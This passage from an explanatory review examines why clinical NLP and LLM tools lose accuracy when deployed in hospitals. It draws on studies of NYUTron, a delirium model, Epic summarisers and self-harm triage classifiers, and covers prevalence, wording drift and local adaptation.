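It is also debatable whether dispatchers should have acted on every alert. By doing so, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances as emergencies, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The total number of emergency ambulances would have risen by 2.7%. An ambulance service might accept that increase for a condition that kills within minutes, but it could not decide this from the software's accuracy alone.

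A more basic problem was downtime, which a test on stored recordings could not have revealed. Because of it, the software processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 incoming calls, and its 85% sensitivity applies only to those calls. Across all calls, it would have detected about 64% of cardiac arrests, fewer than the dispatchers recognised on their own.

### NYUTron's prediction of readmissions

NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, built a language model called NYUTron from its own records. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT-type model on 7.25 million notes from four hospitals, then fine-tuned it separately for five prediction tasks. The task they studied most closely was predicting from a discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

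They tested the readmission model in three ways, each closer to real use than the one before:

| Test | Period of the test notes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | January 2011 to May 2021, same as training | 0.841 |
| Later notes | June to December 2021 | 0.802 |
| Live use | January to April 2022 | 0.787 |

The AUROC fell by 0.054 in total, and nearly three quarters of that loss had already appeared in the test on later notes. The researchers could therefore anticipate most of the decline without connecting the model to the live record system.

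Longer notes may have contributed to the decline. NYUTron cuts off each note after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Discharge notes averaged about 960 words in the stored collection and almost 1,200 in the live period, so the model probably processed a smaller share of each live note. Its accuracy also varied from month to month and between departments and patient groups, and Jiang and colleagues left the reasons to future work.

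The live results also show how much work the predictions would create. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 (11.2%) led to a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron identified 82.3% of these, but with a PPV of 20.6%, which means it flagged about 13,100 discharges, or 45% of the total. The researchers had set a low threshold to find at least 80% of readmissions, and NYUTron still met that target in live use. But a flagged patient was less than twice as likely to be readmitted as the average patient.

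Six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted and judged 27 of them preventable. If that share applies to all its correct predictions, about one in 18 of its flags was for a preventable readmission.

NYUTron had looked better in a small comparison with doctors. Six physicians and NYUTron each read 20 stored discharge notes, 11 from patients who were later readmitted. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 9. The typical physician had the same false alarm rate but identified only half of the readmissions. In live use, at the same threshold, NYUTron wrongly flagged about 40% of the patients who were not readmitted. Nine patients are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, so the model may not have become worse on this measure. But a hospital that used the small comparison to plan its follow-up calls would have expected far fewer calls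 than live use required.

Jiang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning at two of the group's hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. At each hospital, the model had a higher AUROC when fine-tuned on that hospital's own labelled discharge notes than when fine-tuned on the other's. The best results came from training first on notes from all four hospitals and then fine-tuning on local notes. The Cleveland Clinic's heart surgery model, by contrast, kept its accuracy at two sister hospitals without local fine-tuning.

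The researchers did not test any change in care, so this study does not show that NYUTron's predictions help patients. They call for randomised trials of specific responses, such as follow-up calls for patients at low risk and more caution about early discharge for those at high risk.

### A delirium model whose live score rose

Hospital staff often miss delirium, a sudden confusion that is common in older patients. A team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York checks for it with a structured interview, the Confusion Assessment Method. Before the hospital had a prediction model, the team assessed every eligible patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care, but had time to assess each one only once per stay.

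Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, describe a model that prioritizes patients for delirium assessment. Every day, it counts selected words and phrases for diagnoses, symptoms and drugs in the nursing and progress notes from the previous 12 hours. A classifier turns the counts into a score, and a second classifier combines that score with laboratory results, vital signs and other data. The note score was the second most important input, after a record of whether patients knew who and where they were and what day it was. Disorientation is a sign of delirium, so the model may partly be detecting delirium that has already begun.

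| | Test on stored records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Models rarely do so much better in live use than on held-out records from their training years. The most likely explanation is how the hospital identified true cases. Staff used the model's risk score to decide whom to assess. During the 13 months of live testing, they assessed patients in only 3,031 of the 19,615 admissions and found delirium in 519. The live sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply almost the same number of cases, about 540, among all admissions. This suggests that the calculation counted unassessed patients as not having delirium.

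If patients who were never assessed were counted as not having delirium, any patient with delirium whom staff didn't assess because the model rated them as low risk would count as a correct negative. In the stored records, about 5% of patients had delirium. At that rate, there would have been roughly 980 cases in the live period instead of 540. In the worst case, where the model rated all the uncounted patients as low risk, its true sensitivity would be below 50%. The real figure is probably higher, but to measure it, staff would also need to assess a random sample of the low-risk patients.

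The model seemed to help the team find more patients with delirium. The team found 184 cases in 3,992 assessed admissions during a 13-month period before any version of the model was in use, and 519 cases in 3,031 during the live period. Focusing on high-risk patients would raise the share of positive assessments in any case, but the number of cases also rose, even though staff assessed patients in fewer admissions. However, the live period came about four years later, and the patients assessed then had more illnesses. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the model.

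The effect on care is equally unclear. During the live period, a larger share of patients received benzodiazepines or the antipsychotic olanzapine, but those who did got lower daily doses. The median stay was also longer, at 13.1 days compared with 6.8. Friedman and colleagues attribute the longer stays to sicker patients and more delirium, and acknowledge that their explanation for the changes in medication is speculative.

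*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, November 2026) summarised a study of the same model at Mount Sinai Morningside, another hospital in the group. Without retraining, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 there, down from 0.94 at its original hospital. Its PPV was 25.9%, compared with 19.4% at the original hospital, so about three in four alerts at Morningside were false. The monthly rate of positive assessments rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model went live, but the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

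The result comes from a single move within one health system, which is too little evidence for Yesil's conclusion that models using clinical text can work at separate hospitals without local fine-tuning. If the Morningside team also assessed mainly high-risk patients, the AUROC there has the same uncertainty about missed cases.

### LLM assistants inside the record

Several hospitals have added LLM assistants that summarise a patient's record or answer questions about it. Many of these assistants have no earlier accuracy score on comparable records, partly because researchers seldom use real patient records. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

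A score for the LLM alone would also be a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy, because the assistant's answers depend on which parts of the record it receives. Griot describes a chatbot that a Belgian university hospital built into its Epic record system. The chatbot runs an open model, Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own computers, and a search step selects the text the model uses to answer. If the search misses the relevant note, even a capable model can give an incomplete or wrong answer.

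Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool used across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters, using an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good summary may not need most of them, and the percentage doesn't show whether the unused notes contained anything important. The article nevertheless treats the low percentage as a failure in itself.

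The researchers measured accuracy with a second AI system, which split each summary into single statements and checked them for hallucinations, meaning claims the record does not support. It flagged 11.8% of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, an average of about seven per summary.

That figure depends on how reliable the automated checker is. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and then compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, where the two agreed on 97% of 295 statements. The 3% disagreement is a quarter of the error rate the checker reported, so the true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false flag and about 15% if every one were a missed error. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging a checker that was then used on hundreds. The article's claim that the tool "fabricated" the flagged statements is stronger than the evidence, because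 a flag is only an automated judgement.

The tool's summaries were also inconsistent. In 385 cases with two versions of a summary, both had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. Some differences may be harmless, such as when one version omits a minor condition. But the error count for one version is a poor predictor of errors in the next, and two doctors could start work on the same patient with different information.

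In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little checking. Their caution seems justified given the number of flagged statements. Checking the output also limits the time the tool can save, and only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient.

### Why users' ratings are weak evidence

Hospitals can collect users' opinions much more easily than they can check answers against the patient's record. Stanford's assistant, which answers staff questions about patients, shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%.

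In the later months, staff at Stanford rejected about 39% of the answers they rated. The share of all answers that were unsatisfactory may have been much lower, because people may be more likely to rate an answer when they are annoyed. For example, if users disliked 10% of the answers, and rated 6% of those but only 1% of the answers they liked, they would rate 1.5% of all answers, and 40% of their ratings would be rejections. These hypothetical rates almost exactly match the Stanford pattern, but other combinations would fit equally well, so the true share can't be calculated from the ratings.

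People who rate the assistant also differ from those who don't. Unell and colleagues found that resident doctors used the assistant often without rating it, while registered nurses gave ratings at a much higher rate. Ratings were also more common in primary care departments and inpatient wards than elsewhere. If the assistant worked well for nurses and badly for residents, the average rating would overstate how well it worked for residents.

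Even a complete set of ratings would not measure accuracy. A user may reject a correct answer because it is too long or in the wrong format, or approve a wrong one without noticing the mistake. The second case is more dangerous because an unnoticed error can affect treatment.

Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, before the assistant replied, whether the user would reject its answer. They retrained it each week and tested it on the following week's ratings, and it reached an AUROC of 0.719. Adding the user's profession and department, and which LLM would answer, raised the AUROC by 16% over using the question alone. Such predictions could help a hospital decide which answers need an extra check, but they can't replace checking, because the model was trained only to predict what users dislike.

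### How the definition of an error changes the rate

The 11.8% from Mount Sinai is a share of statements, so it cannot be compared directly with the 42% of GPT-4's emergency summaries in San Francisco that contained invented details. Each Mount Sinai summary had about 60 statements, so most summaries would have at least one flag unless the flags were concentrated in a few. Even if a tool got only 1% of its statements wrong, about 45% of summaries of that length would contain at least one error, if errors occurred independently.

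Drafts by AI scribes raise the same problem. Suppose reviewers compare 100 draft notes, each containing 50 statements, with recordings of the consultations. They find 80 wrong or invented statements across 40 of the notes. Ten of these errors, in eight notes, could affect treatment. The clinicians then correct and sign the drafts, but 15 of the signed notes still contain at least one error.

| Measure | Error rate |
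|---|---|
| Wrong statements, as a share of all statements | 1.6% |
| Drafts with at least one error | 40% |
| Drafts with an error that could affect treatment | 8% |
| Signed notes with at least one error | 15% |

All four rates describe the same scribe and the same consultations. A developer could accurately report an error rate of 1.6% and an outside auditor could just as accurately report 40%. A hospital that compared the two figures might conclude that the scribe had become 25 times worse after it left the developer. A comparison is fair only if both sides count the same things in the same unit and apply the same threshold for seriousness.

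Omissions make the error rate even harder to define. A missing allergy is not a wrong statement, so an error rate per statement usually excludes it. To count omissions, reviewers need the recording and have to decide what the note should have contained, which clinicians can disagree about.

In a mock consultation, an actor follows a script, so reviewers know exactly what the note should contain and no real patient's privacy is at stake. But actors may speak more clearly than patients and stay closer to the point. As with prepared cases, a low error rate in mock consultations may not carry over to a noisy clinic where a relative interrupts. An audit that includes both mock and real consultations should report their error rates separately.

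Auditors can count errors in drafts to measure how well the scribe works, or in signed notes to measure the accuracy of what enters the patient's record. If a scribe makes few errors, clinicians may start to check its drafts less carefully, so better drafts could in principle lead to signed notes that are no more accurate. An auditor can detect this only by keeping both versions and comparing them with the recording.

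## Why accuracy falls

A clinical language-processing system can lose accuracy because clinicians elsewhere use different words, true cases are rarer, or notes arrive unfinished or in another format. The system may also have learned one hospital's habits instead of the signs of an illness, or the hospital may have changed since the developers collected the notes. Part of a measured drop can come from labels made under a different annotation guideline, and part of the loss in practice can come from how people use the output. Several of these causes often act at once, and an overall score can't separate them.

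### Different words for the same problem

Triage notes are short, hurried descriptions of why a patient has come to the emergency department. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that finds cases of self-harm in these notes. The model's developers trained it at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, a large city hospital in Australia. At Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a rural part of the same state, its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

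The model represents each note by its words and short phrases. Each term gets a weight, called TF-IDF, that is higher if the term is frequent in the note and rare in other notes. A set of decision trees then turns the weights into a score. Such a model treats "overdose" and "OD" as unrelated terms, so it has to learn separately that each points to self-harm.

The study covers 399,111 notes from the city hospital and 171,170 from the regional one, all from 2012 to 2017. Experts in suicide prevention labelled 1.4% of the city notes and 1.7% of the regional notes as self-harm. Higher prevalence tends to raise AUPRC, so the difference in prevalence can't explain the drop at the regional hospital.

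Chen and colleagues averaged the word weights across each hospital's notes to get a word profile, then measured the similarity of the two profiles on a scale up to 1. They also listed the terms that mattered most for recognising self-harm at each hospital. Each term had to be statistically associated with self-harm and in the top 5% by contribution to a trained model's predictions.

| | Single words | Two-word phrases | Three-word phrases |
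|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two profiles | 0.822 | 0.628 | 0.473 |
| Important terms, city hospital | 472 | 701 | 637 |
| Important terms, regional hospital | 365 | 460 | 426 |
| Important at both | 213 | 156 | 136 |

Nearly half of the city hospital's important single words were also important at the regional hospital, but only about a fifth of its phrases were. The shared terms were mostly plain descriptions of self-harm, such as "overdose", "self inflicted" and "with razor blade". "Recent relationship breakdown" and "social stressors" were important only in the city, where the emergency department has its own mental health team. The regional hospital has no such team, and the terms important only there included "with police" and "section 351", the part of the state's mental health law that allows police to apprehend a person.

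The phrase "section 351" helps to identify self-harm in the regional hospital's notes, but a model trained on the city hospital's notes would learn little from it. City staff also used the term, since "351" appears among the keywords for one group of their self-harm notes, but it was a less useful clue there.

The notes differed more in wording than in subject. Chen and colleagues used software to group each hospital's self-harm notes by meaning and found 74 topics at the city hospital and 30 at the regional one. Every regional topic had a close match in the city, but ten city topics, mainly about psychiatric conditions and overdoses, had none at the regional hospital. The topics' keywords overlapped much less than their meanings did. In the Mayo Clinic's asthma study, two hospitals also recorded similar facts in different words.

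None of this proves that wording caused the drop. The patients, the staff and possibly the labelling also differed, and the researchers did not retest the model with only the wording changed. They also give no score for a model trained on the regional hospital's own notes, so those notes may be harder to classify.

The comparison may exaggerate the differences. Any two sets of notes share fewer three-word phrases than single words, so some of the decline from 0.822 to 0.473 would probably appear even between two samples from one hospital. The city hospital also had about 5,600 self-harm notes, while the regional one had about 2,900. An equally useful term is more likely to pass a statistical test in the larger set, which could make it look specific to the city. Chen and colleagues think LLMs might handle differences in wording better, but did not test any.

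Abbreviations can be even more local than phrases. *NOBLE* describes software that missed "No W" in a physical examination. The annotators knew from the surrounding list that it meant "no wheezing", but the software's vocabulary did not include "W" as a term for wheezing.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MedError*, examined the errors of four systems on 4,237 notes from three hospitals. When looking for patients who needed help moving, for example from a bed to a chair, the systems missed many more cases than they wrongly flagged, mostly because clinicians had only implied the need. When looking for falls, the systems made a wide range of false positive errors, largely because "fall" has several meanings.

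### Fewer true cases

PPV can drop sharply even if a system works exactly as before. Suppose it reads N notes, of which a share p are true cases. It correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. It also wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of the other notes, where specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

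With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, 10,000 notes would give these results:

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the number of false flags hardly changes, because most notes are non-cases in both settings, but there are only a tenth as many true cases to find. Staff would see five correct flags for every false one at 10% prevalence, and more than two false flags for every correct one at 1%. F1 also falls because it includes PPV, but AUROC would stay the same.

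Prevalence can differ enough between real hospitals to affect a system's PPV. *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research* (Fu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scan reports of silent brain infarcts from the Mayo Clinic and Tufts Medical Center in Boston. Silent brain infarcts are areas of the brain damaged by a blocked blood vessel in people who have had no stroke symptoms. They have no billing code, so the text of the report is usually the only record. Among patients over 50 who had a CT scan, the prevalence was 12.5% at Mayo and 7.4% at Tufts. The hypothetical system above would have a PPV of about 0.87 at Mayo and 0.78 at Tufts.

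Fu and colleagues suggest that Mayo sees more patients referred from far away, who may differ from the mainly local and regional patients at Tufts. They also learned that Tufts radiologists had left some silent infarcts out of their reports because they considered them clinically unimportant. A finding can therefore be less common in the notes than in the patients. A system can't extract a finding that nobody wrote down, and a reference standard made from the same reports won't reveal the omission.

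The number of infarcts the reports omitted is hard to estimate. Four neuroradiologists reread 81 scans from each hospital and agreed moderately with the labels taken from the reports (kappa = 0.68). But they agreed no better with one another (kappa = 0.66), so some of the mismatch could come from scans that are difficult to read.

The PPV calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant when a system moves, but they may not. If a hospital sees more mild or doubtful cases, its doctors may describe them more vaguely, so the system may miss more of them. Fu and colleagues found that Tufts reports used less definite wording for silent infarcts than Mayo reports did.

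### Templates, headings and copied text

The brain scan reports also differed in format. Tufts's templated reports averaged 368 words and punctuation marks, compared with 217 for Mayo's untemplated ones. "No acute territorial infarct" was a standard phrase at Tufts but never appeared in the Mayo reports. Mayo's doctors graded damage to the brain's white matter as "mild", "moderate" or "severe", while those at Tufts more often described what the scan showed. Yet the overall similarity of the two sets was 0.82, so reports can be very similar overall and still differ in the few phrases that a system depends on. Fu and colleagues did not run an extraction system on the reports, so they can't say how much these differences would reduce accuracy.

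The rule-based pneumonia system that did well on Utah's emergency notes and imaging reports did much worse on Utah's discharge summaries. According to *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, the system's PPV on discharge summaries was 88.3% at the VA, which built it, and 65.5% at the University of Utah. Its sensitivity was almost the same, at 93.0% and 92.7%. Prevalence can't explain the difference in PPV, because pneumonia was the diagnosis in 48.0% of the VA's labelled summaries and 45.4% of Utah's.

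The system uses section headings to separate a final diagnosis from, for example, a past illness. Across all types of note, its most common error was to miss a heading or assign it to the wrong category. Utah's discharge summaries caused further errors because their "hospital course" sections contained much more background, including diagnoses that doctors had considered and later ruled out. The system often mistook an early suspicion of pneumonia for the final diagnosis.

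The researchers then added 34 rules, most of them for Utah's headings, and the PPV on discharge summaries rose to 75.0%. The new rules recovered less than half of the loss, which suggests that the longer narratives mattered at least as much as the unfamiliar headings. Each test used only 100 notes, so this split is approximate.

Copied text can also cause errors. In an emergency note, "Impression" can introduce the emergency doctor's own diagnosis or the conclusion of a radiology report pasted into the note. The VA developers wrote a rule to distinguish the two. Doctors also copy text from one day's note to the next. If they copy "possible pneumonia" from Monday's note into each note through Thursday, a system can flag the patient every day, even after a scan has ruled out pneumonia.

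The accuracy of LLMs also depends on the format of the record. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* reports that extraction failed in 22 of 300 cases (7.3%) because of formatting errors, parsing errors or empty values. Mistakes in the tool's logic after correct extraction were less common.

### Missing and unfinished notes

A live system can process only the notes that the hospital's software sends it. Suppose it detects 90% of the cases described in those notes, but 20% of all cases appear only in social workers' notes, which it never receives. It will then find 72% of all cases (0.90 × 0.80). A test on the notes it does receive would still show a sensitivity of 90%.

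Finding every place where a record stores a piece of information is difficult. In *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*, Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues (2019) describe large hospital systems with 50 to 100 fields for systolic blood pressure. Choosing the wrong field can change what a program measures. An early version of one of their programs overestimated how many patients were at risk of kidney injury because it counted all the drugs doctors had ordered, including some that patients never received.

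Accuracy can also fall because a live system may run while a discharge summary is still a draft or before anyone has started it, whereas a stored research collection usually contains the final version. Kirkendall and colleagues encountered similar delays in record-keeping at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, in software that compares drug orders with what patients receive. In an emergency, a doctor may give an order aloud and enter it later. Until then, the software finds a drug without an order and may raise a false alarm.

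The Cincinnati team waits 30 minutes for the missing order to appear. A longer wait would prevent more false alarms but would also delay warnings about real errors. Kirkendall and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and most of their examples concern drug data. But the same trade-off applies to notes, since a system that waits for the final version may answer too late to be useful.

### Clues to the hospital instead of the illness

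Developers often combine notes from several hospitals so that a model sees more varied language. This can reduce accuracy in practice if true cases are much more common in one hospital's notes. Suppose half of hospital A's training notes mention drug abuse and only a fifth of hospital B's do. If hospital A's notes always use the heading "SocHx", the model can learn that "SocHx" makes drug abuse more likely. This association improves the model's score on internal tests, which use held-out notes from the same collection. If the model later processes notes from all of hospital A's patients, few of whom abuse drugs, it will flag too many of them.

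*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in the social history sections of real notes. Current or past drug abuse was recorded in 41.1% of 2,528 sections from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, and in 19.8% of 1,877 sections from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, the Boston collection. The researchers think the gap mostly reflects how the notes were selected by the creators of the corpus, who deliberately added cases with important risk factors.

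Ding and colleagues repeatedly drew 2,000 training notes in which half of the Washington notes and a fifth of the Boston notes were positive. They tested the models on sets of 500 other notes, changing how the positive notes were divided between the two hospitals. Each test set had the same overall share of positive notes and the same mix of hospitals as the training set, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the changed link between hospital and label.

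A simple classifier based on single words had an AUPRC between 0.87 and 0.95. Its AUPRC fell as more of the positive notes came from Boston, the opposite of the pattern in training.

The researchers then trained a version that was told which hospital each note came from, so it had less need to infer this from the wording. To classify a new note x, it calculates the probability of drug abuse (y) as if the note came from each hospital z in turn, then averages the results according to each hospital's share of the training notes:

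P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The range narrowed to 0.90–0.94, which is good evidence that clues to the hospital had caused much of the drop. However, when a larger share of the positive notes came from Washington than in training, the adjusted model scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the ordinary one, because guessing the hospital had become more useful.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on neural networks. They trained the models on data in which positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them on data with the ratio reversed. They measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of source and label. Ordinary models scored 0.83 on the social history notes and only 0.37 on predicting death from MIMIC-III data.

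When the researchers discarded training examples until positives were equally common in both sources, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.47. Predicting death was hard even without the misleading clue, which accounted for only part of the poor result. More complicated remedies mostly helped less than this balancing. Accuracy on test data that resembled the training data poorly predicted accuracy after the reversal. Hospitals will seldom see a complete reversal, and Tan and colleagues found that accuracy declined roughly in step with the size of the shift.

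A model can pick up the same sort of clue within one hospital. Tan and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for conversations about a patient's goals for care near the end of life. If most of the training notes that record these conversations come from palliative care specialists, the system may learn to recognise the specialists' style. It could then miss a similar conversation in a surgeon's note.

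Some misleading clues come from a note's wording rather than its source. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a classifier for the chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. Reports of normal X-rays often mentioned the examination itself, while abnormal ones named a disease. In the study, adding the words "chest examination" to every report changed no diagnosis but reduced the classifier's sensitivity to abnormal findings by 2.2%. The effect is small, but the added words clearly caused it because the researchers changed nothing else.

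### Changes at the same hospital

All of these problems can occur even at a system's original hospital, for example when new record software introduces new templates and headings. The AUROC of NYUTron, the readmission model, fell by about 0.04 on notes from the seven months after its training period, but that test doesn't show why.

*Time Matters* (2024) tests biomedical language models across different periods and also finds that changes in the data affect performance.

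*AI Gone Astray* (2022) shows how researchers can look for the cause of a fall in accuracy. The study trained models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston from 2008 to 2010. It tested the models on other patients from those years, then on patients from 2011 to 2013, 2014 to 2016 and 2017 to 2019. In October 2015, the hospital switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10.

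To isolate the effect of the new codes, the researchers removed the nine inputs that depended on them, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and trained a new model with the same settings. If only the original model loses accuracy after the switch, the codes are the likely cause. If both models do, a change in patients or treatment is more likely. To check for such changes, the researchers also plotted when sepsis began, how often staff took samples for microbiology and how they used antibiotics.

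These models use coded data, but a change of codes can also affect text systems. Researchers sometimes take their reference standard from billing codes, as Deng and colleagues did for their Boston test. If the codes change, a system's measured accuracy could change even if its output stays the same.

New record software can also reduce accuracy by renaming or splitting the fields that a model uses. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tests many models on MIMIC-III data under several schemes for training on earlier records and testing on later ones. For this study, experts grouped the raw fields into clinical concepts, so that two names for the same measurement count as one input. The paper describes this representation as robust to change. Standardising the headings and abbreviations in notes follows the same logic.

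The Melbourne study gives a rough idea of how stable clinical wording is. Chen and colleagues selected the important terms separately for each year from 2012 to 2017. Only 20 single words, nine two-word phrases and two three-word phrases were selected every year at both hospitals, mostly basic terms such as "overdose" and "suicidal". The true turnover is probably lower, because single years contain fewer self-harm notes and useful terms could be missed by chance.

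Drift can also leave AUROC, the usual score, unchanged. This happened with the kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

An LLM vendor may replace the model while the notes and the hospital stay the same. Instructions that developers refined to prevent one model's errors may not suit the next. The Calgary results suggest that a replacement with a better average score could still be worse on the condition a hospital needs it for.

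### Sorting the errors

Reading individual errors can help distinguish these causes. In *A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) defined 43 types of error, based partly on the mistakes two Mayo Clinic systems made at two other healthcare providers in the region. One system, a BERT model that finds sentences about falls, had an F1 of 0.97 at Mayo.

| Falls model | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
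|---|---|---|---|
| Network of community health systems | 0.871 | 0.117 | 0.206 |
| Community clinic and hospital | 0.896 | 0.757 | 0.821 |

Sensitivity was similar at both providers, so the large difference in F1 came from false positives. Lower prevalence would produce this pattern, but if specificity was the same at both, sentences about falls would have to be about 23 times rarer in the network's notes to explain the whole difference in PPV.

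The other system used rules to find signs of delirium. Its F1 was 0.96 at Mayo and 0.498 and 0.596 at the two other providers. The researchers counted patients at Mayo and individual mentions elsewhere, so these scores don't show how much accuracy the system lost.

The two systems made 2,804 apparent errors at the new sites, of which 2,580 were false positives. But Fu and colleagues attributed 1,634 of the apparent errors (58%) to missing annotations, where the human labels left out something they should have included. The systems were therefore more accurate than their scores suggested. This count combines both systems and both sites, so it doesn't show how much missing labels lowered the score of 0.206.

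Negation accounted for another 608 errors, or 22%. The 224 missed cases had different causes, mainly implied meanings, synonyms, unfamiliar word forms and spelling. Differences in wording would be expected to produce misses like these.

The later collection by Liu and colleagues contains 1,187 errors. The most common types are implied meanings, negation and mentions that should not count, such as advice in patient education material. *Development and Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms* describes how sites in ENACT, a US research network, use the same classification when they develop and test systems. Classifying errors still takes expert time. Liu and colleagues tested six LLMs on this task, and the best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of only 0.637 with 15 categories.

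The same type of error can have different causes. A negation error, for example, could come from unfamiliar wording, a new template or a mistake in the labels. The signs below help narrow down the cause, especially when someone can change one thing and run the system again.

| Cause | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Different wording | The system misses cases described in local terms or abbreviations, and finds them when someone substitutes familiar words |
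| Fewer true cases | PPV falls while sensitivity and specificity stay the same |
| New template or headings | Errors cluster in one type of note or one section |
| Copied text | The same false positive recurs in a patient's successive notes |
| Missing note types | The system does well on the notes it receives, but a review of the full record turns up more cases |
| Unfinished notes | The system gives a different answer when it runs again on the final version |
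| Site-specific cues | Accuracy changes when true cases are divided differently between sources, or an irrelevant phrase changes the answer |
| Change over time | Accuracy declines from month to month, or drops after a known change in software, coding or practice |
| New vendor model | The same stored notes produce different answers before and after the update |
| Different annotation guideline | Many of the apparent errors are correct under the original guideline |
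| User behaviour | The output is accurate, but the decisions or signed notes are not |

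## How much local data restores accuracy

A hospital can often recover much of a system's lost accuracy with local data. Researchers call this domain adaptation, which means adjusting a system built on one kind of text so that it works on another. The cheapest adjustments need no training, like the reinterpretation of MedLEE's codes in Boston. Other remedies require more from the hospital:

| Remedy | What the hospital needs |
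|---|---|
| Editing rules | A sample of notes for finding errors, and someone who can write rules |
| Fine-tuning on labelled notes | From about a hundred to several thousand notes, and people with medical knowledge to label them |
| Further pretraining on unlabelled notes | Thousands of notes and a suitable computer, plus labelled notes for the task from somewhere |
| Rewriting an LLM's instructions | A few worked examples, and labelled notes for checking each version |

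The amount of data needed varies widely. About 100 labelled documents were nearly enough for a breast cancer system that moved to the Mayo Clinic. At one hospital, a readmission model was still not much better than guessing after training on 3,451 local notes.

### Edited rules in the COVID-19 symptom project

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) combines patient records from many US health systems. In *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for it to find 20 signs and symptoms of COVID-19. They started with terms from public vocabularies and corrected the errors they found in Mayo Clinic notes. They then ran the rules on notes from the universities of Kentucky and Minnesota, traced the errors to eight of the 20 symptoms, and added rules for those.

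| | Mayo | Kentucky | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled notes | 313 | 20 | 36 |
| F1, rules based on Mayo notes | 0.876 | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| F1, rules after editing | 0.884 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Agreement between annotators (F1) | 0.686 | 0.373 | 0.521 |

The new rules closed about two fifths of the gap between Mayo and each of the other sites. That is probably an overestimate, because the Kentucky and Minnesota scores include the notes that the researchers used to edit the rules. The samples are also so small that the confidence intervals before and after editing overlap. Refining the Mayo asthma rules for Sanford's notes had recovered about three quarters of the loss there.

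Fine-tuning worked less well with so few notes. The researchers trained a clinical BERT model first on Mayo notes alone and then on notes from all three sites. Its F1 rose from 0.442 to 0.492 in Kentucky and from 0.567 to 0.637 in Minnesota, still far below the rules' scores.

The last row of the table shows how well two annotators agreed, treating one person's labels as correct. Both worked at Mayo, where the team had used Mayo notes to write the guideline and train them. They agreed much less on the notes from elsewhere. Some of the apparent errors in Kentucky and Minnesota may therefore be faults in the reference standard, although the annotators discussed and settled their disagreements before anyone scored the rules.

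Liu and colleagues conclude that each site should label and test its own notes, because local staff understand how their clinicians document care. This would also save time. Collecting the notes at Mayo took four months because every site had to de-identify its notes first. The project did not test whether local annotators would agree more often. Local labelling makes it easier for sites to differ in what they count as a symptom, as the annotators of the four negation corpora did, so the sites would still need a shared guideline and some notes that everyone labels.

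### Labelled notes for de-identification

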